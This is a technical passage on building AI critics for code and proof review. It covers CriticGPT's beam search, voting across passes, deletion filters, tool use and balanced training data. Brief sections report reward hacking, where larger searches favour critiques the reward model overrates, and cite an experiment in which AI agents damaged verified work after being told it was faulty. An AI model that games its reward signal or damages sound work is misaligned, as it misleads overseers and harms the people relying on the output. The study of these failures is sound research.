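Critics can also help people whose ratings train a model. False alarms then waste the raters' attention, as in code review, and missed flaws lead to rewards for bad work, as in automatic training. McAleese and colleagues built CriticGPT for this purpose but didn't know which balance between false alarms and missed flaws would produce the best model. Finding out would require collecting new critiques and human ratings and training a new model for each balance, which they judged prohibitively expensive.

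They assumed instead that helping raters catch more bugs leads to better models. They also noted that it might not, because a critic could introduce consistent biases into the ratings, which could make the trained model worse.

No later study appears to have run the experiment with human raters. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) came closest in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained models on short programming tasks, using unit tests in place of people. Each run took about 64 hours of processor time, so they repeated only the most important settings. When they randomly reversed the test results for all of the answers to a task, up to 20% of the time, the trained model's average score stayed within one percentage point of the score with correct results, although the uncertainty allows for larger losses. They also tried unequal rates of false acceptance and false rejection, but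 they caution that their design can't show whether precision or recall matters more in general. Random reversals also don't imitate the errors of a rater who is tired or has believed a persuasive false claim.

The results from automatic training give a weak reason to favour recall here, because rewarding bad work does more damage than rejecting good work. This reason holds only if raters can recognise most of the false claims. If they kept believing a critic that objects to harmless code, such as a function that opens files only for reading, the trained model would learn to avoid writing such code.

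A cheaper experiment could rule out some bad settings by comparing raters' verdicts before and after they see critiques from two or three operating points. Researchers should also check whether the raters' mistakes follow a pattern, because a model can learn a consistent mistake.

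## Force Sampling Beam Search

McAleese and colleagues used Force Sampling Beam Search (FSBS) to adjust CriticGPT's balance between precision and recall after training. FSBS generates 28 critiques of each answer, some short and some long. It scores each critique by taking a reward model's prediction of human ratings and adding a bonus for every problem the critique reports, then picks the critique with the highest total. A larger bonus favours longer critiques.

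### How the search works

A language model writes until it produces an end marker, and CriticGPT tended to produce one after only a few comments. In its critiques, CriticGPT quotes a piece of the answer, called a highlight, and then comments on it. Every highlight opens with three backticks, which mark the start of a code block. FSBS gets longer critiques by adding these backticks to an unfinished critique, which forces CriticGPT to quote something else. CriticGPT then almost always criticises what it quoted.

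The search has five steps:

1. Add the opening characters to an empty critique and sample four continuations. Each one runs until the critic ends it, so it may contain several highlights.
2. Score the four critiques with the reward model and select the best two.
3. Remove the end marker from each of the two, along with the last paragraph if it contains no highlight. (CriticGPT's critique of the file function ends with such a paragraph, which says only that the issues must be addressed.) Add the opening characters again and sample four continuations of each critique.
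4. Keep selecting the best two and extending them until there have been four rounds of sampling.
5. From all the critiques written in all the rounds, choose the one with the highest value of:

reward score + LENGTH_MODIFIER × number of highlights

Keeping only the most promising partial outputs at each stage is called beam search. "Force sampling" refers to the forced quotation.

Let *n* be the number of continuations, *k* the number of critiques selected for extension, and *d* the number of rounds. The first round produces *n* critiques. Each of the other *d* − 1 rounds extends *k* critiques in *n* ways, which produces *nk* more. The total is:

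*n* + *nk*(*d* − 1) = *n*[*k*(*d* − 1) + 1]

With *n* = 4, *k* = 2 and *d* = 4, the total is 4 × (2 × 3 + 1) = 28 critiques, 4 from the first round and 8 from each of the other three.

Forcing guarantees that the search produces long critiques, but the critiques it doesn't extend stay on the list, so the search can still select a short one from the first round.

### A worked selection

Suppose the search has produced three critiques of the file function. The reward scores are made up, and the prefix test and the symbolic links count here as two separate flaws.

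- Critique A has two highlights. It reports the faulty prefix test and complains about the printed error messages.
- Critique B has four. It adds the problem with symbolic links, and a nitpick about opening files only for reading.
- Critique C has five. It adds the imaginary `..` attack.

| LENGTH_MODIFIER | A (reward 1.6) | B (reward 1.2) | C (reward 0.6) | Winner |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.6 | A |
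| 0.1 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.1 | A |
| 0.4 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 2.6 | B |
| 0.8 | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.6 | C |

The modifier is how much reward the search will give up for one more highlight. B has two more highlights than A and a reward 0.4 lower, so it scores higher than A once the modifier exceeds 0.2. C has one more highlight than B and a reward 0.6 lower, so it scores highest once the modifier exceeds 0.6.

Moving from A to B raises recall from one of the two flaws to both and leaves precision at 50%. Moving from B to C adds only a hallucinated flaw, which lowers precision to 40%. The reward model gave C a low score, but a high enough modifier outweighs this because the bonus is the same for false claims as for true ones.

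Some critiques are never selected, whatever the modifier. If B's reward were 0.9, A would score higher than B whenever the modifier was below 0.35, and C would score higher than B whenever it was above 0.3. Raising the modifier would switch the selection from A, with two highlights, to C, with five, even if a reader would prefer B.

The search uses the modifier only in its last step, since the earlier selections depend on reward scores alone. A team can therefore run the search once, save the 28 critiques and their scores, and change the balance later by picking the winning critique for a different modifier, with no retraining or further sampling. But a modifier that suits one reward model may not suit another. If a new reward model's scores were spread twice as widely, the same modifier would have half the effect.

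### The measured trade-off

McAleese and colleagues tested four modifiers, chosen to match the 10th, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of length among the critiques sampled during the search. They also ran the same search with ordinary ChatGPT as the critic, using the reward model they had trained for critiques.

| Length percentile | Average highlights, CriticGPT | Average highlights, ChatGPT |
|---|---:|---:|
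| 10th | 2 | 4 |
| 25th | 3 | 5 |
| 50th | 4 | 6 |
| 75th | 5 | 7 |

The 50th percentile was the default, and most published CriticGPT results use it. The median critique had four highlights. It would have had three if every continuation had contained exactly one, so CriticGPT must often have written more than the one comment it was forced to make.

Contractors compared the critiques on bugs that people had already detected. As the modifier rose, CriticGPT's critiques became more comprehensive and contained more spurious claims, so the four settings traced a curve. (Contractors working with CriticGPT did better than any point on it.)

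Both axes of this curve are Elo scores, so they don't show how many extra false claims come with each extra bug found. A team that wants to weigh false claims against missed bugs needs those counts, so it would have to label the claims itself at each setting. The spurious-claims axis also combines nitpicks with hallucinated bugs, although a reader may mind one much more than the other.

Without the search, CriticGPT was more conservative. Its claims were much more precise, but it could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT on these bugs. McAleese and colleagues attribute this partly to its caution and partly to its training, which used less computing power than ChatGPT's. A version of ChatGPT with training similar to CriticGPT's had lower precision and recall than CriticGPT.

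The search made CriticGPT's critiques more comprehensive on the detected bugs and generally helped it catch inserted ones. Forcing the critic to make more comments seems to have led it to report some types of error that it had learned to omit in training.

ChatGPT also became more comprehensive with the search, but it didn't reach high precision at any setting. Even at its shortest setting, it averaged four highlights, as many as CriticGPT did at its default. The search can only choose among the critiques that the critic writes, so if nearly all of them contain a false claim, even a good reward model can do little more than pick the least bad one. The search therefore works best with a critic that is already precise.

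Even with both the trained critic and the search, McAleese and colleagues describe the rate of nitpicks and hallucinated bugs as still quite high.

### Dependence on the reward model

The reward model's scores determine which critiques the search extends, and they also count towards the final choice. If an unusual but correct comment is scored too low in the first round, the search may never extend the critique containing it. If a confident false claim is scored too high, both of the selected critiques may contain it, in which case every critique extended from them will too.

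The reward model learned from contractors' overall ratings. Contractors had instructions to favour critiques that were accurate, comprehensive and concise and that avoided nitpicks, so the score already reflects some balance between these qualities. Where contractors couldn't tell that a claim was false, the reward model had no reason to learn that it was. (How such errors enter a critic's training is a separate problem.)

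Searching through more critiques can make a reward model's errors matter more, because the highest score may belong to the critique whose quality the model overestimates most. If 28 critiques are equally good and their scores contain independent random errors, the highest score will on average be about two standard deviations too high, compared with about one for four critiques. The effect in FSBS is probably smaller, since many of the 28 critiques share text and therefore share errors.

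Best-of-N sampling is a simpler search in which a model writes N answers and a reward model picks one. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that as N grows, the quality of the chosen answer first rises and then falls. With more samples, the search finds more unusual answers, unlike those the reward model was trained on, which get high scores for the wrong reasons. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows mathematically that this rise and fall is inevitable for a broad class of selection methods, including best-of-N.

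Beam search can go wrong in the same way. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) describes a problem with 12 partial solutions, in which the search chose a wrong path that scored −3.0405 over the correct one, which scored −3.0496. It also examines 25 cases in which keeping one path at each step led to the right answer and keeping four led to a wrong one. The wrong path consistently had the higher score.

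Those 25 cases were selected because the wider search failed, so the average effect could be much milder. For one model, Qwen, the success rate was 71.3% with one path and 71.4% with four, so the extra computation barely helped but did no overall harm. The scorer in these tests was also cruder than a trained reward model, since it measured only how probable the text was under the model.

McAleese and colleagues used 28 samples throughout, so their results don't show whether a larger search would make critiques better or worse. A team that wants to enlarge the search should check the winning critiques on work with known flaws and on sound work. The reward score can't test this, because a larger search will usually raise it even when the critiques get worse.

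### Forced comments on sound work

All 28 critiques begin with a forced quotation, so the search can't return a critique that lists no flaws. If the answer is sound, every setting of the modifier will therefore produce at least one spurious claim. The search also loses useful information by removing the end marker, since a critic may stop because it has no more flaws to list.

Suppose a critic using FSBS reviews 100 answers, 10 of them faulty, and makes four claims about each. All 360 claims about the sound answers will be spurious, so even if the other 40 are correct, precision will be 10%. In general, if a critic makes the same number of claims about every answer, its precision can't exceed the share of answers that are faulty. The reward model might choose shorter critiques for sound answers, but even one claim about each would add up to 90 spurious claims.

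The published trade-off curve doesn't show this problem because every answer in the test set had a known bug. When McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on answers that a reviewer had rated "flawless", they used the version without the search, which could report that an answer had no problems.

No one seems to have directly measured what FSBS does to sound work, but experiments with prompts suggest that the risk is real. Jin and Chen raised false rejections with a prompt that asked for an explanation and a fix only if the model had first judged the program faulty, which is much gentler than forcing a comment. Farrag cites a 2026 experiment by Mao and colleagues in which AI agents were told that work already verified as correct was faulty, and then damaged it. Forcing a quotation similarly presupposes that something is wrong.

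One remedy is to decide whether to criticise an answer before starting the search, as Saunders and colleagues did with a separate score. Another is to include an empty critique among the candidates, which works only if the reward model learns when an empty critique is right. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026) describes a way to teach this using critiques of video captions, where one permitted critique states that the caption is accurate and needs no edits. The researchers trained a reward model to accept this statement for corrected captions and reject it for faulty ones. They also trained it to reject made-up criticisms of corrected captions, so it learned to penalise both missed errors and invented ones.

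### What the search costs

FSBS samples 28 continuations and scores 28 critiques to produce one. The continuations build on text the critic has already written, so the search generates less text than sampling 28 complete critiques would. If each continuation added one comment, the search would generate 28 comments to produce a critique of at most four, or about seven times as much text as writing four comments directly. Sampling 28 independent critiques of four comments each would generate 112 comments. CriticGPT's continuations often contained several comments, so the search generated more text in practice than in this example.

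*Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* notes that scoring a finished text takes significantly fewer resources than generating one.

The search also adds delay. The critic can write the continuations within a round in parallel, but a new round can't start until the previous one has been scored. With the settings above, a fifth round would add 8 samples, while sampling eight continuations at a time instead of four would double the total to 56.

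These drawbacks matter little when the reader is a contractor who spends around fifty minutes on each review, but they matter more in a product that reviews every code change and has to respond quickly.

### Later methods

FSBS appears to have fallen out of use. No later system seems to use it under its original name, though OpenAI may still use it internally. In June 2024, OpenAI said it was starting to bring models like CriticGPT into its process for rating answers, and presented the search as a way to make critiques as helpful as possible for that work. But in a 2025 post, Trębacz and colleagues wrote that CriticGPT was designed for simpler tasks and "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice". Trębacz had devised the search, but she doesn't mention it in the post or in her talk about OpenAI's new code reviewer.

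The new reviewer sets the balance with an instruction. In the talk, Trębacz called the number of issues to report the "most basic knob". An instruction needs no reward model or extra samples, and it lets the reviewer report nothing. But it is less exact than a numerical modifier, and a new model may respond differently to the same instruction, so a team has to measure the balance again after each model update.

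Extra computation can instead let the reviewer reason longer before answering. Trębacz and colleagues varied the reviewer's reasoning budget and found that even with a small one, it caught a large share of the known serious issues. Larger budgets mostly improved calibration and reduced false alarms. The test used issues that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed, so it couldn't show whether new claims made with a larger budget were true.

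Other researchers also sample several critiques and score them, but without forcing comments. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) presents DeepSeek-GRM, a model that writes critiques to grade answers. It samples many critiques, each with its own grade, and a second reward model scores them. Only the better half count towards the final grade. This filters out poor critiques but doesn't produce a longer one for a person to read.

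The video researchers also used their reward model to choose the best of several critiques, then had a model use it to revise the caption. They measured the result with BLEU-4, which counts overlapping word sequences between a caption and a reference. Choosing from 16 critiques instead of using just one raised the score from 15.2 to 20.1. Writing 16 captions and choosing the best, without a critique, scored 25.1. Sampling more answers may therefore be more effective when the goal is a better answer and nobody needs to read the critique. The researchers left pruning during the search, the part that most resembles FSBS, to future work.

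## Repeated passes, filters and tools that remove false claims

A developer who can't retrain a critic can still change its instructions, run it several times, check its claims afterwards or give it more evidence. Some of these methods only trade missed flaws for false alarms, while others can reduce both.

### Instructions about what to report

Trębacz and colleagues plotted the precision and recall of their code reviewers under instructions ranging from strict to permissive. Changing the instructions raised one measure but lowered the other, while using a better model raised both. GPT-5.1-Codex, a newer model trained in code review, had higher precision and recall than GPT-5 with repository access and special scaffolding.

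The same prompt can produce different precision and recall in two models. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8* warns that this model may follow phrases such as "be conservative" or "don't nitpick" more faithfully than earlier models. It may investigate the code just as thoroughly and find the bugs, but leave out those it judges too minor. Precision typically rises, but measured recall can fall. A team that tests a new model with an old prompt could therefore conclude that the model is worse at finding bugs when it is only reporting fewer of them.

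Anthropic recommends asking the critic to report every issue with a confidence level and a severity, and filtering the issues in a later step. The prompt then doesn't need to say how harmful errors are, which distorted the probability estimates of the models that Kudum and colleagues tested. If the critic has to filter its own claims, the prompt should name a concrete threshold. Anthropic's example is to report any bug that could cause incorrect behaviour, a failed test or a misleading result, and to omit only pure style or naming issues.

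A prompt can also limit the number of nitpicks. The sample instructions in Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop* allow five per review, plus a count of the rest. They reserve the label "Important" for problems that would break behaviour, leak data or breach a policy. Under these rules, CriticGPT's comment that the file function can't write would be a nitpick, and its warning about error messages would be important only if it identified a concrete leak.

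None of these instructions removes a false claim that the critic makes with high confidence. A critic with high confidence in the false claim that `abspath` leaves `..` in place would report the imaginary attack even if told to report only severe and certain problems. Instructions can also have side effects. Jin and Chen found that asking for an explanation and a fix increased false rejections.

### Counting votes across repeated passes

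Critics give different answers when they run more than once, so a builder can run several passes and decide how many must report a problem before the reader sees it. If each pass reports a problem with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least *k* of *n* passes report it is:

P(at least *k* of *n*) = Σ C(*n*, *j*) *p*<sup>*j*</sup> (1 − *p*)<sup>*n* − *j*</sup>, summed from *j* = *k* to *n*

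Here C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* passes out of *n*. Suppose each pass finds a certain real flaw half the time and makes a certain false claim 10% of the time. With five passes, the results are:

| Passes that must agree | Real flaw reported | False claim reported |
|---|---:|---:|
| Single pass, for comparison | 50% | 10% |
| At least 1 of 5 | 97% | 41% |
| At least 2 of 5 | 81% | 8% |
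| At least 3 of 5 | 50% | 0.9% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 19% | 0.05% |

Requiring more votes lowers both recall and the number of false claims, but the available trade-offs are better than a single pass. Compared with a single pass, requiring two votes raises recall from 50% to 81% and slightly reduces false claims. Requiring three keeps recall at 50% and removes more than nine in ten false claims.

The benefit depends on how easy the flaw is to find. If each of five passes had only a 20% chance of finding a flaw, at least one would report it 67% of the time, but at least three would report it only 6% of the time. A majority vote therefore discards most of the hard flaws, which readers are most likely to need help with.

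A low threshold avoids much of this loss. According to *Bug bot efficiency*, a forum post that quotes the makers of the coding tool Cursor, an early version of their reviewer ran eight passes, dropped bugs that only one pass had found, and had another model check the rest for false positives. With the probabilities above, the two-pass minimum alone would keep the real flaw 96% of the time and the false claim 19% of the time.

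A model can also read several reviews and merge them into one, instead of counting votes. Zeng and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to write up to ten reviews and merge them. The merged review had a higher F1 than a single review, and recall improved more than precision. They also merged reviews from different models, which may notice different flaws.

### When the passes share errors

The table assumes that each pass makes its mistakes independently. But passes by one model share the same training and prompt, and all lack whatever information the prompt leaves out, so they often make the same mistake.

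Suppose the false claim appears in 10% of reviews because the critic misunderstands a library function that one program in ten uses. The critic will make the claim on every pass over those programs and never on the others, so requiring three votes, or even five, leaves the rate at 10%. Similarly, if a critic always finds the same half of the real flaws and never finds the rest, its recall will be 50% whether it makes one pass or a hundred.

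Most cases fall in between. If half of the 10% came from a shared misunderstanding and half from random slips, a three-vote rule would still let through about 5% of the false claims instead of 0.9%, because voting removes only the slips. The remaining errors are probably the more persuasive ones, since the same argument for them appears each time.

Dong's experiment on defective programs shows that repeated passes can be far from independent. Given the rate for a single pass, eight independent passes would have flagged 60% of the programs at least once, but the actual figure was 30% because the critic kept finding the same defects.

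Varying the passes can make their errors less alike. Cursor's reviewer shuffled the order of the code changes for each pass, and a team can also use different models or prompt each pass to look for a different kind of flaw. Variation can't help when every pass lacks the same fact, such as what a function in another file returns.

### Rejecting a proof after one objection

In a proof, one fatal error is enough to make the whole argument fail. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* therefore uses the most sensitive voting rule, in which a proof fails as soon as any pass finds an error. The paper compares three ways of arranging the passes:

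- The simple version has the critic read the whole proof several times.
- The vertical version splits the proof into short chunks and has the critic examine each one closely, with the whole proof available as context.
- The progressive version starts with the whole proof, then examines its halves, then its quarters. It stops when it finds an error, so it spends little on proofs with obvious mistakes.

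With *n* rounds, the progressive version makes at most 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 checks. The researchers mostly used three rounds, or up to seven checks. On 1,000 graded solutions to olympiad problems, GPT-5 mini had these results:

| Method | Faulty proofs rejected | Sound proofs rejected |
|---|---:|---:|
| One reading | about 66% | 8.3% |
| Progressive, up to seven checks | 81.6% | 15.0% |

(The 66% follows from the paper's other figures for the single reading.)

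Seven independent readings, each with the single reading's error rates, would have rejected nearly all of the faulty proofs and 45% of the sound ones. The comparison is rough because most of the progressive checks cover only part of the proof, but it suggests that the checks tend to miss the same flaws and raise the same false alarms. This overlap would limit both how many more faulty proofs the checks catch and how many more sound ones they reject.

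If one proof in ten were faulty, the progressive method would reject about four more sound proofs than a single reading for each extra faulty one it caught. This overstates the problem, because some proofs marked as correct contain errors. The researchers examined 20 of GPT-5 mini's rejections of such proofs under the progressive method and found a critical error in 10, a minor one in 6 and no real problem in 4. They didn't examine the single reading's false alarms, which may also include real errors, so it isn't clear how much of the increase in false alarms from 8.3% to 15.0% comes from bad labels.

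For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a much smaller model, 18 of 20 such rejections had no basis. If any single pass can veto a proof, one invented flaw is enough to reject a correct one.

Majority voting, by contrast, hardly changed the performance of GPT-5 mini or the other tested critic as the number of passes grew. The researchers explain that any one pass is unlikely to find an error in a proof, so the passes that miss it usually outnumber the ones that find it. This matches the 6% in the example above.

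Results also depend on how the passes divide up the work. On the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 points out of 42 without any checking. When it revised its own solutions, it scored 17 with twelve whole-proof checks per round and 22 with the progressive method, which used about a quarter fewer tokens. Six problems are too few to establish the size of the difference, but checking parts of a proof closely seems a better use of computation than checking the whole proof repeatedly.

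### Scores before and after the critique

A cheaper approach is to have the model score its own work. Saunders and colleagues trained their critic to answer two yes-or-no questions as well as to write critiques. Before the critique, it judged whether the answer contained any flaws, which they called critiqueability. Afterwards, it judged whether the critique was valid and helpful. They turned each judgement into a score using the probabilities the model gave to the two words:

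score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

A team can use the critiqueability score as a gate, running the critic only on answers that score high enough. For example, suppose 10 of 100 answers are faulty and the critic makes two claims about every answer. If it identifies one real flaw in each faulty answer, 10 of its 200 claims are right, a precision of 5%. A gate that lets through 9 of the faulty answers and 18 of the sound ones would leave 54 claims, 9 of them right. Precision would rise to 17%, but the critic would miss one flaw it would otherwise have found. Gating helps most with a critic that can't return an empty list, such as one using Force Sampling Beam Search.

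The helpfulness score applies to individual critiques. In the experiment with human labelers, Saunders and colleagues generated eight short critiques of each summary, removed duplicates and showed the rest in order of helpfulness, with the scores visible. Because ranking doesn't remove any critiques, it can't lower recall for a reader who finishes the list, and it puts the highest-scoring critiques first for anyone who stops early.

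The labelers seem to have coped well with the weaker suggestions. For the misleading summaries, whose writers judged the critiques, 71% of the critiques from assisted labelers were valid, compared with 73% from unaided ones. The number of valid critiques per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96 with assistance. The experiment didn't include an unranked list, so it doesn't show how much the ranking contributed.

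Both scores come from the model that wrote the critique, so they can share its misunderstandings. But Saunders and colleagues found signs that their models could recognise some poor answers without being able to say what was wrong with them. So if an answer has a high critiqueability score but every critique of it scores badly, a person should probably check the answer.

### Filters that only delete

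A second-pass filter reads each claim and decides whether to keep it. If it keeps a share *a* of the true claims and a share *b* of the false ones, and precision was *p* beforehand, then:

precision after filtering = *ap* / (*ap* + *b*(1 − *p*))

recall after filtering = *a* × recall before filtering

A filter cannot raise recall because it only removes claims. It is worth using if it loses fewer true claims than a stricter instruction would at the same precision, so a team should compare the two on its own test set.

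ByteDance uses such a filter in its code reviewer. *BitsAI-CR* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a first model that looks for violations of 219 review rules and a second that accepts or rejects each resulting comment. The second model is meant to catch errors such as a comment that advised removing an underscore from a variable name that had none.

On 1,397 samples of ByteDance's code, the filter raised precision from 57.0% to 65.6% and lowered recall from 45.5% to 39.8%. (The paper's text gives a larger rise in precision, from 54.5% to 67.1%.) The first set of figures implies that the filter deleted about 17 false comments and 7 true ones out of every 100, so about 30% of the deleted comments were right. With the checking times used earlier for single claims, deleting them makes sense if catching a real problem is worth less than 40 minutes.

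That condition is harder to meet for bugs than for style. On code defects, recall fell from 43.7% to 33.8%, so the filter discarded more than a fifth of the defects the first model found. A team could avoid this loss by filtering comments about naming and readability strictly and letting more doubtful bug reports through.

Sun, Xu and colleagues also tested three forms of output for the filter on 400 comments:

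| Filter's output | Precision | Recall | Seconds per comment |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Verdict only | 63.3% | 77.5% | 1.7 |
| Reasons, then verdict | 65.8% | 81.8% | 31.0 |
| Verdict, then reasons | 77.1% | 69.0% | 1.7 |

They chose the last one. Training the model to justify its verdicts appears to have made it stricter. Because the verdict comes first, the system can stop after that one word and skip the reasons. The first and third rows imply about 200 valid comments in the test, but the second implies 225, so at least one figure in the second row may be wrong.

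*OpenCodeReview* describes a more cautious filter for Alibaba's code review tool. The reviewing agent can search the whole repository, but the filter receives only the code change and the comments. It deletes a comment only if the change itself contradicts it. If a comment depends on something in another file, the filter keeps it, because the agent may have found evidence that the filter doesn't have. If the system can't parse the filter's response, it keeps every comment.

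The filter uses the same model as the reviewer. The paper argues that withholding the agent's exploration stops the model from simply confirming its earlier conclusions. The tool's results on AACR-Bench, beside those of Claude Code's review command with the same models, were:

| Model | OpenCodeReview: precision | OpenCodeReview: recall | Claude Code: precision | Claude Code: recall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
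| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.9% | 20.0% | 7.2% | 28.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 37.8% | 11.7% | 15.9% | 12.7% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 25.2% | 18.3% | 8.2% | 23.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 28.9% | 15.7% | 8.4% | 20.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 30.6% | 12.7% | 8.3% | 16.1% |

OpenCodeReview had much higher precision and lower recall than Claude Code in every pair. With Opus 4.8, its precision was more than twice as high and its recall was only one point lower. With Opus 4.6, it made 889 comments and Claude Code made 5,980.

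The benchmark's list of issues is probably incomplete, which would make all of the precision figures too low, possibly more so for the reviewer that leaves more comments. But for Claude Code with Opus 4.6 to reach 33.9% precision, about 29% of its unmatched comments would have to be real issues, even if none of OpenCodeReview's were. The incomplete list is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference in precision.

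We don't know how much of this comes from the filter. The paper credits the filter but doesn't report a test with it turned off, and the two tools also differ in how they choose files, search the repository and apply review rules. Like other checks that use only the code change, the filter would probably keep most nitpicks and the imaginary `..` attack.

Neither filter can add claims of its own. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, likewise recommends that systems that search for vulnerabilities use a separate validator that can't file its own findings. Otherwise the validator's new claims would reach the reader without a second check. Builders can use a general model as a filter, as HalluJudge does, or train one for the job, which is a form of meta-verification. Training may matter a lot, since in ByteDance's test, adding a filter to the untuned version of its model raised precision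 only from 7.65% to 7.70%.

### Tools, tests and time to think

Filters and votes can only sort claims a critic has already made. Giving the critic better evidence can also change which claims it makes, so this is the most promising way to reduce both missed flaws and false claims.

A reviewer that sees only the lines a developer changed may warn that a value could be missing when the calling function has already checked for that, and may overlook a change that breaks another file. Reading the callers would prevent both errors. Trębacz and colleagues had people judge GPT-5's comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. With only the changed code, GPT-5 found many important problems but also raised many false alarms. When it could explore the repository and run code, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms, probably because it could read the callers. Training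 a model specifically for review improved the results further.

Access alone doesn't make a critic precise, though. Claude Code could also explore the repositories in the AACR-Bench test, but most of its comments matched no known issue. The critic has to use its tools to check its claims as well as to find more things to comment on.

The verification step in Anthropic's commercial reviewer tests candidate findings against the code's actual behaviour to remove false ones. This costs more than a quick read. Anthropic reports that a review averages $15 to $25 and takes around 20 minutes.

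Running code is especially useful against confident false claims. A short script can call the file function with `/safedir/../etc/passwd` and show that the function refuses it, so a reviewer can reject the hallucinated flaw without having to remember what `abspath` does. The same script can create `/safedir_old/secrets.txt`, request it and show that the function opens it, which gives the reader proof of a real flaw.

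Tests can find flaws as well as confirm them. Anthropic describes an agent that infers general properties a piece of code should have, then tries many inputs to find one that violates a property. The agent found bugs in widely used Python packages, including NumPy and Pandas. The researchers still validated the results by hand, which is sensible because a failed test may mean that the agent inferred a property the code was never meant to have.

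Claims about data can go through a statistical test instead. Li, Vajipey and colleagues (2024), in *CriticAL*, built a critic of scientific models, meaning statistical descriptions of how a dataset came about. It works in four steps:

1. A language model proposes a way in which the scientific model might fail to fit the data, and writes a Python function that measures it. For example, the function might compare radon levels in basements with those on first floors.
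2. The system runs the function on the real data and on many artificial datasets generated by the scientific model.
3. It calculates the share of artificial datasets whose value is at least as large as the real one. This is the p-value. If it is very small, the scientific model rarely produces what the data show.
4. It adjusts the p-values for the number of proposals and keeps only the claims that remain below a chosen threshold.

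The last step corrects for false alarms that accumulate over many tests, as they do when every claim from repeated passes is kept. With 24 independent proposals and a threshold of 5%, a correct model would fail at least one test 71% of the time. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, here to about 0.2%, which keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at or below 5%. When Li and colleagues tested the system on correct models, the false alarm rate closely followed the chosen threshold. A builder can therefore set the rate in advance, which can't be done with a prompt.

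In one demonstration, researchers removed the variable for building floor from a model of radon levels and generated 20 critiques. Five passed the test. Four correctly said that radon varied by floor, and the fifth noted a real mismatch in the range of values without identifying the cause. A plain language model given the same task recommended generic additions, including irrelevant variables that the researchers had planted.

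The method works only where the thing under review can generate data to compare with reality, so it doesn't work for proofs or most code. It also doesn't remove nitpicks, because with enough data even a trivial mismatch will pass the test.

Trębacz and colleagues found that more time to reason helps mainly by improving calibration and reducing false alarms. But cutting the reasoning budget hurt recall more on model-written code than on human-written code, so a team that reviews mostly model-written code should check the effect on recall before choosing a smaller budget.

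### An order in which to try them

1. Give the critic the material a competent person would want, such as the whole repository, the specification or the cited papers, and let it run code where that is safe. This is the change most likely to reduce both kinds of error.
2. Ask for every issue, with a confidence and a severity for each. Test any claim that a script can settle, and drop it if a valid test refutes it.
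3. Add a filter that can only delete. Start with one that removes only contradicted claims, and have someone read a sample of the deletions to see how many were real flaws.
4. If recall is still too low, add passes that differ in model, prompt or focus. Try requiring two votes before requiring a majority, and let a single objection decide only where one flaw is fatal and the critic is strong. This comes late because five passes cost about five times as much as one.
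5. Set the final cut-off last, using the costs of a missed flaw and a false alarm. Earlier steps change the curve, so a cut-off chosen before them will probably be wrong.

A critic that can't return an empty list needs a gate from the start.

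## Why training can teach critics to nitpick and invent problems

Prompts, votes and filters work with habits a critic already has, many of which come from training. Training gives a critic examples to imitate, or rewards some of its critiques more than others. If training doesn't penalize false claims, or doesn't reward a correct "no problems found", it will tend to produce a critic that reports too many problems.

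### Too little practice at finding nothing wrong

A critic trained only on faulty answers is never rewarded for accepting an answer. Most of CriticGPT's training answers contained a bug inserted by a contractor, so reporting no problems in those answers was always wrong. Saunders and colleagues' critic had to critique even perfect answers.

Kong and colleagues measured the effect of such data when they trained a critic of mathematical proofs. They had experts annotate about 2,000 proofs, choosing the ones on which a checking model was least consistent. Many of these hard cases contained errors, so the training data leaned towards faulty proofs. To balance it, they had models repair faulty proofs by following the experts' corrections, and kept about 1,200 repaired proofs that DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.5 judged correct. On 94 proofs held back from training, the critic's error rates at each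 stage were:

| Training | Valid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs accepted |
|---|---:|---:|
| None (original model) | 23.9% | 48.4% |
| Reward for the right verdict | 34.5% | 32.7% |
| Reward for the verdict and the explanation | 33.9% | 27.9% |
| The same, with more annotated proofs, mostly faulty | 43.2% | 20.2% |
| The same, with repaired proofs added | 18.6% | 23.0% |

Training on the extra faulty proofs made the critic stricter, and training on the repaired ones removed more than half of its false rejections with only a small increase in missed errors. If one proof in ten were invalid, the precision of its rejections would rise from 17% to 32%. Repaired proofs may be especially useful because each one closely resembles a faulty proof, so the critic can't tell them apart by style. But models rather than experts approved the repairs, and any errors those models missed would train the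 critic to accept faulty work.

An easier remedy is to repeat the correct examples during training. In *LEDGE*, Agarwal, Gangrade and colleagues (2026) trained a critic that compares a generated image with the request behind it and lists the edits needed. Only 191 of the 1,530 training images (12.5%) were correct, so they used each of those three times, raising the share to 30%. They also saved many versions of the critic during training and, from those that edited at most 10% of the correct images in a separate set, chose the one that diagnosed errors best.

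On the test images, the trained critic asked for edits to 6.5% of the correct ones, down from 22.0% for the same model before training. Its rate of exact diagnoses rose from 33.3% to 70.8%. The training also taught the critic what the errors looked like, so the improvement can't all be credited to the repetition. The untrained model's 22.0% was partly due to the output format. When a different prompt asked that model to name a single error, keep the image or send it for review, it asked for edits to only 7.3% of the correct images.

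### Why faulty examples are needed too

Balancing the data by leaving out deliberately faulty answers would be a mistake. McAleese and colleagues trained versions of CriticGPT only on comparisons of critiques of code without inserted bugs. These versions did much worse on both inserted bugs and bugs that people had detected. GPT-4 scored the critiques using the questions that contractors normally answered, and the results were poor enough that the researchers didn't present a human evaluation.

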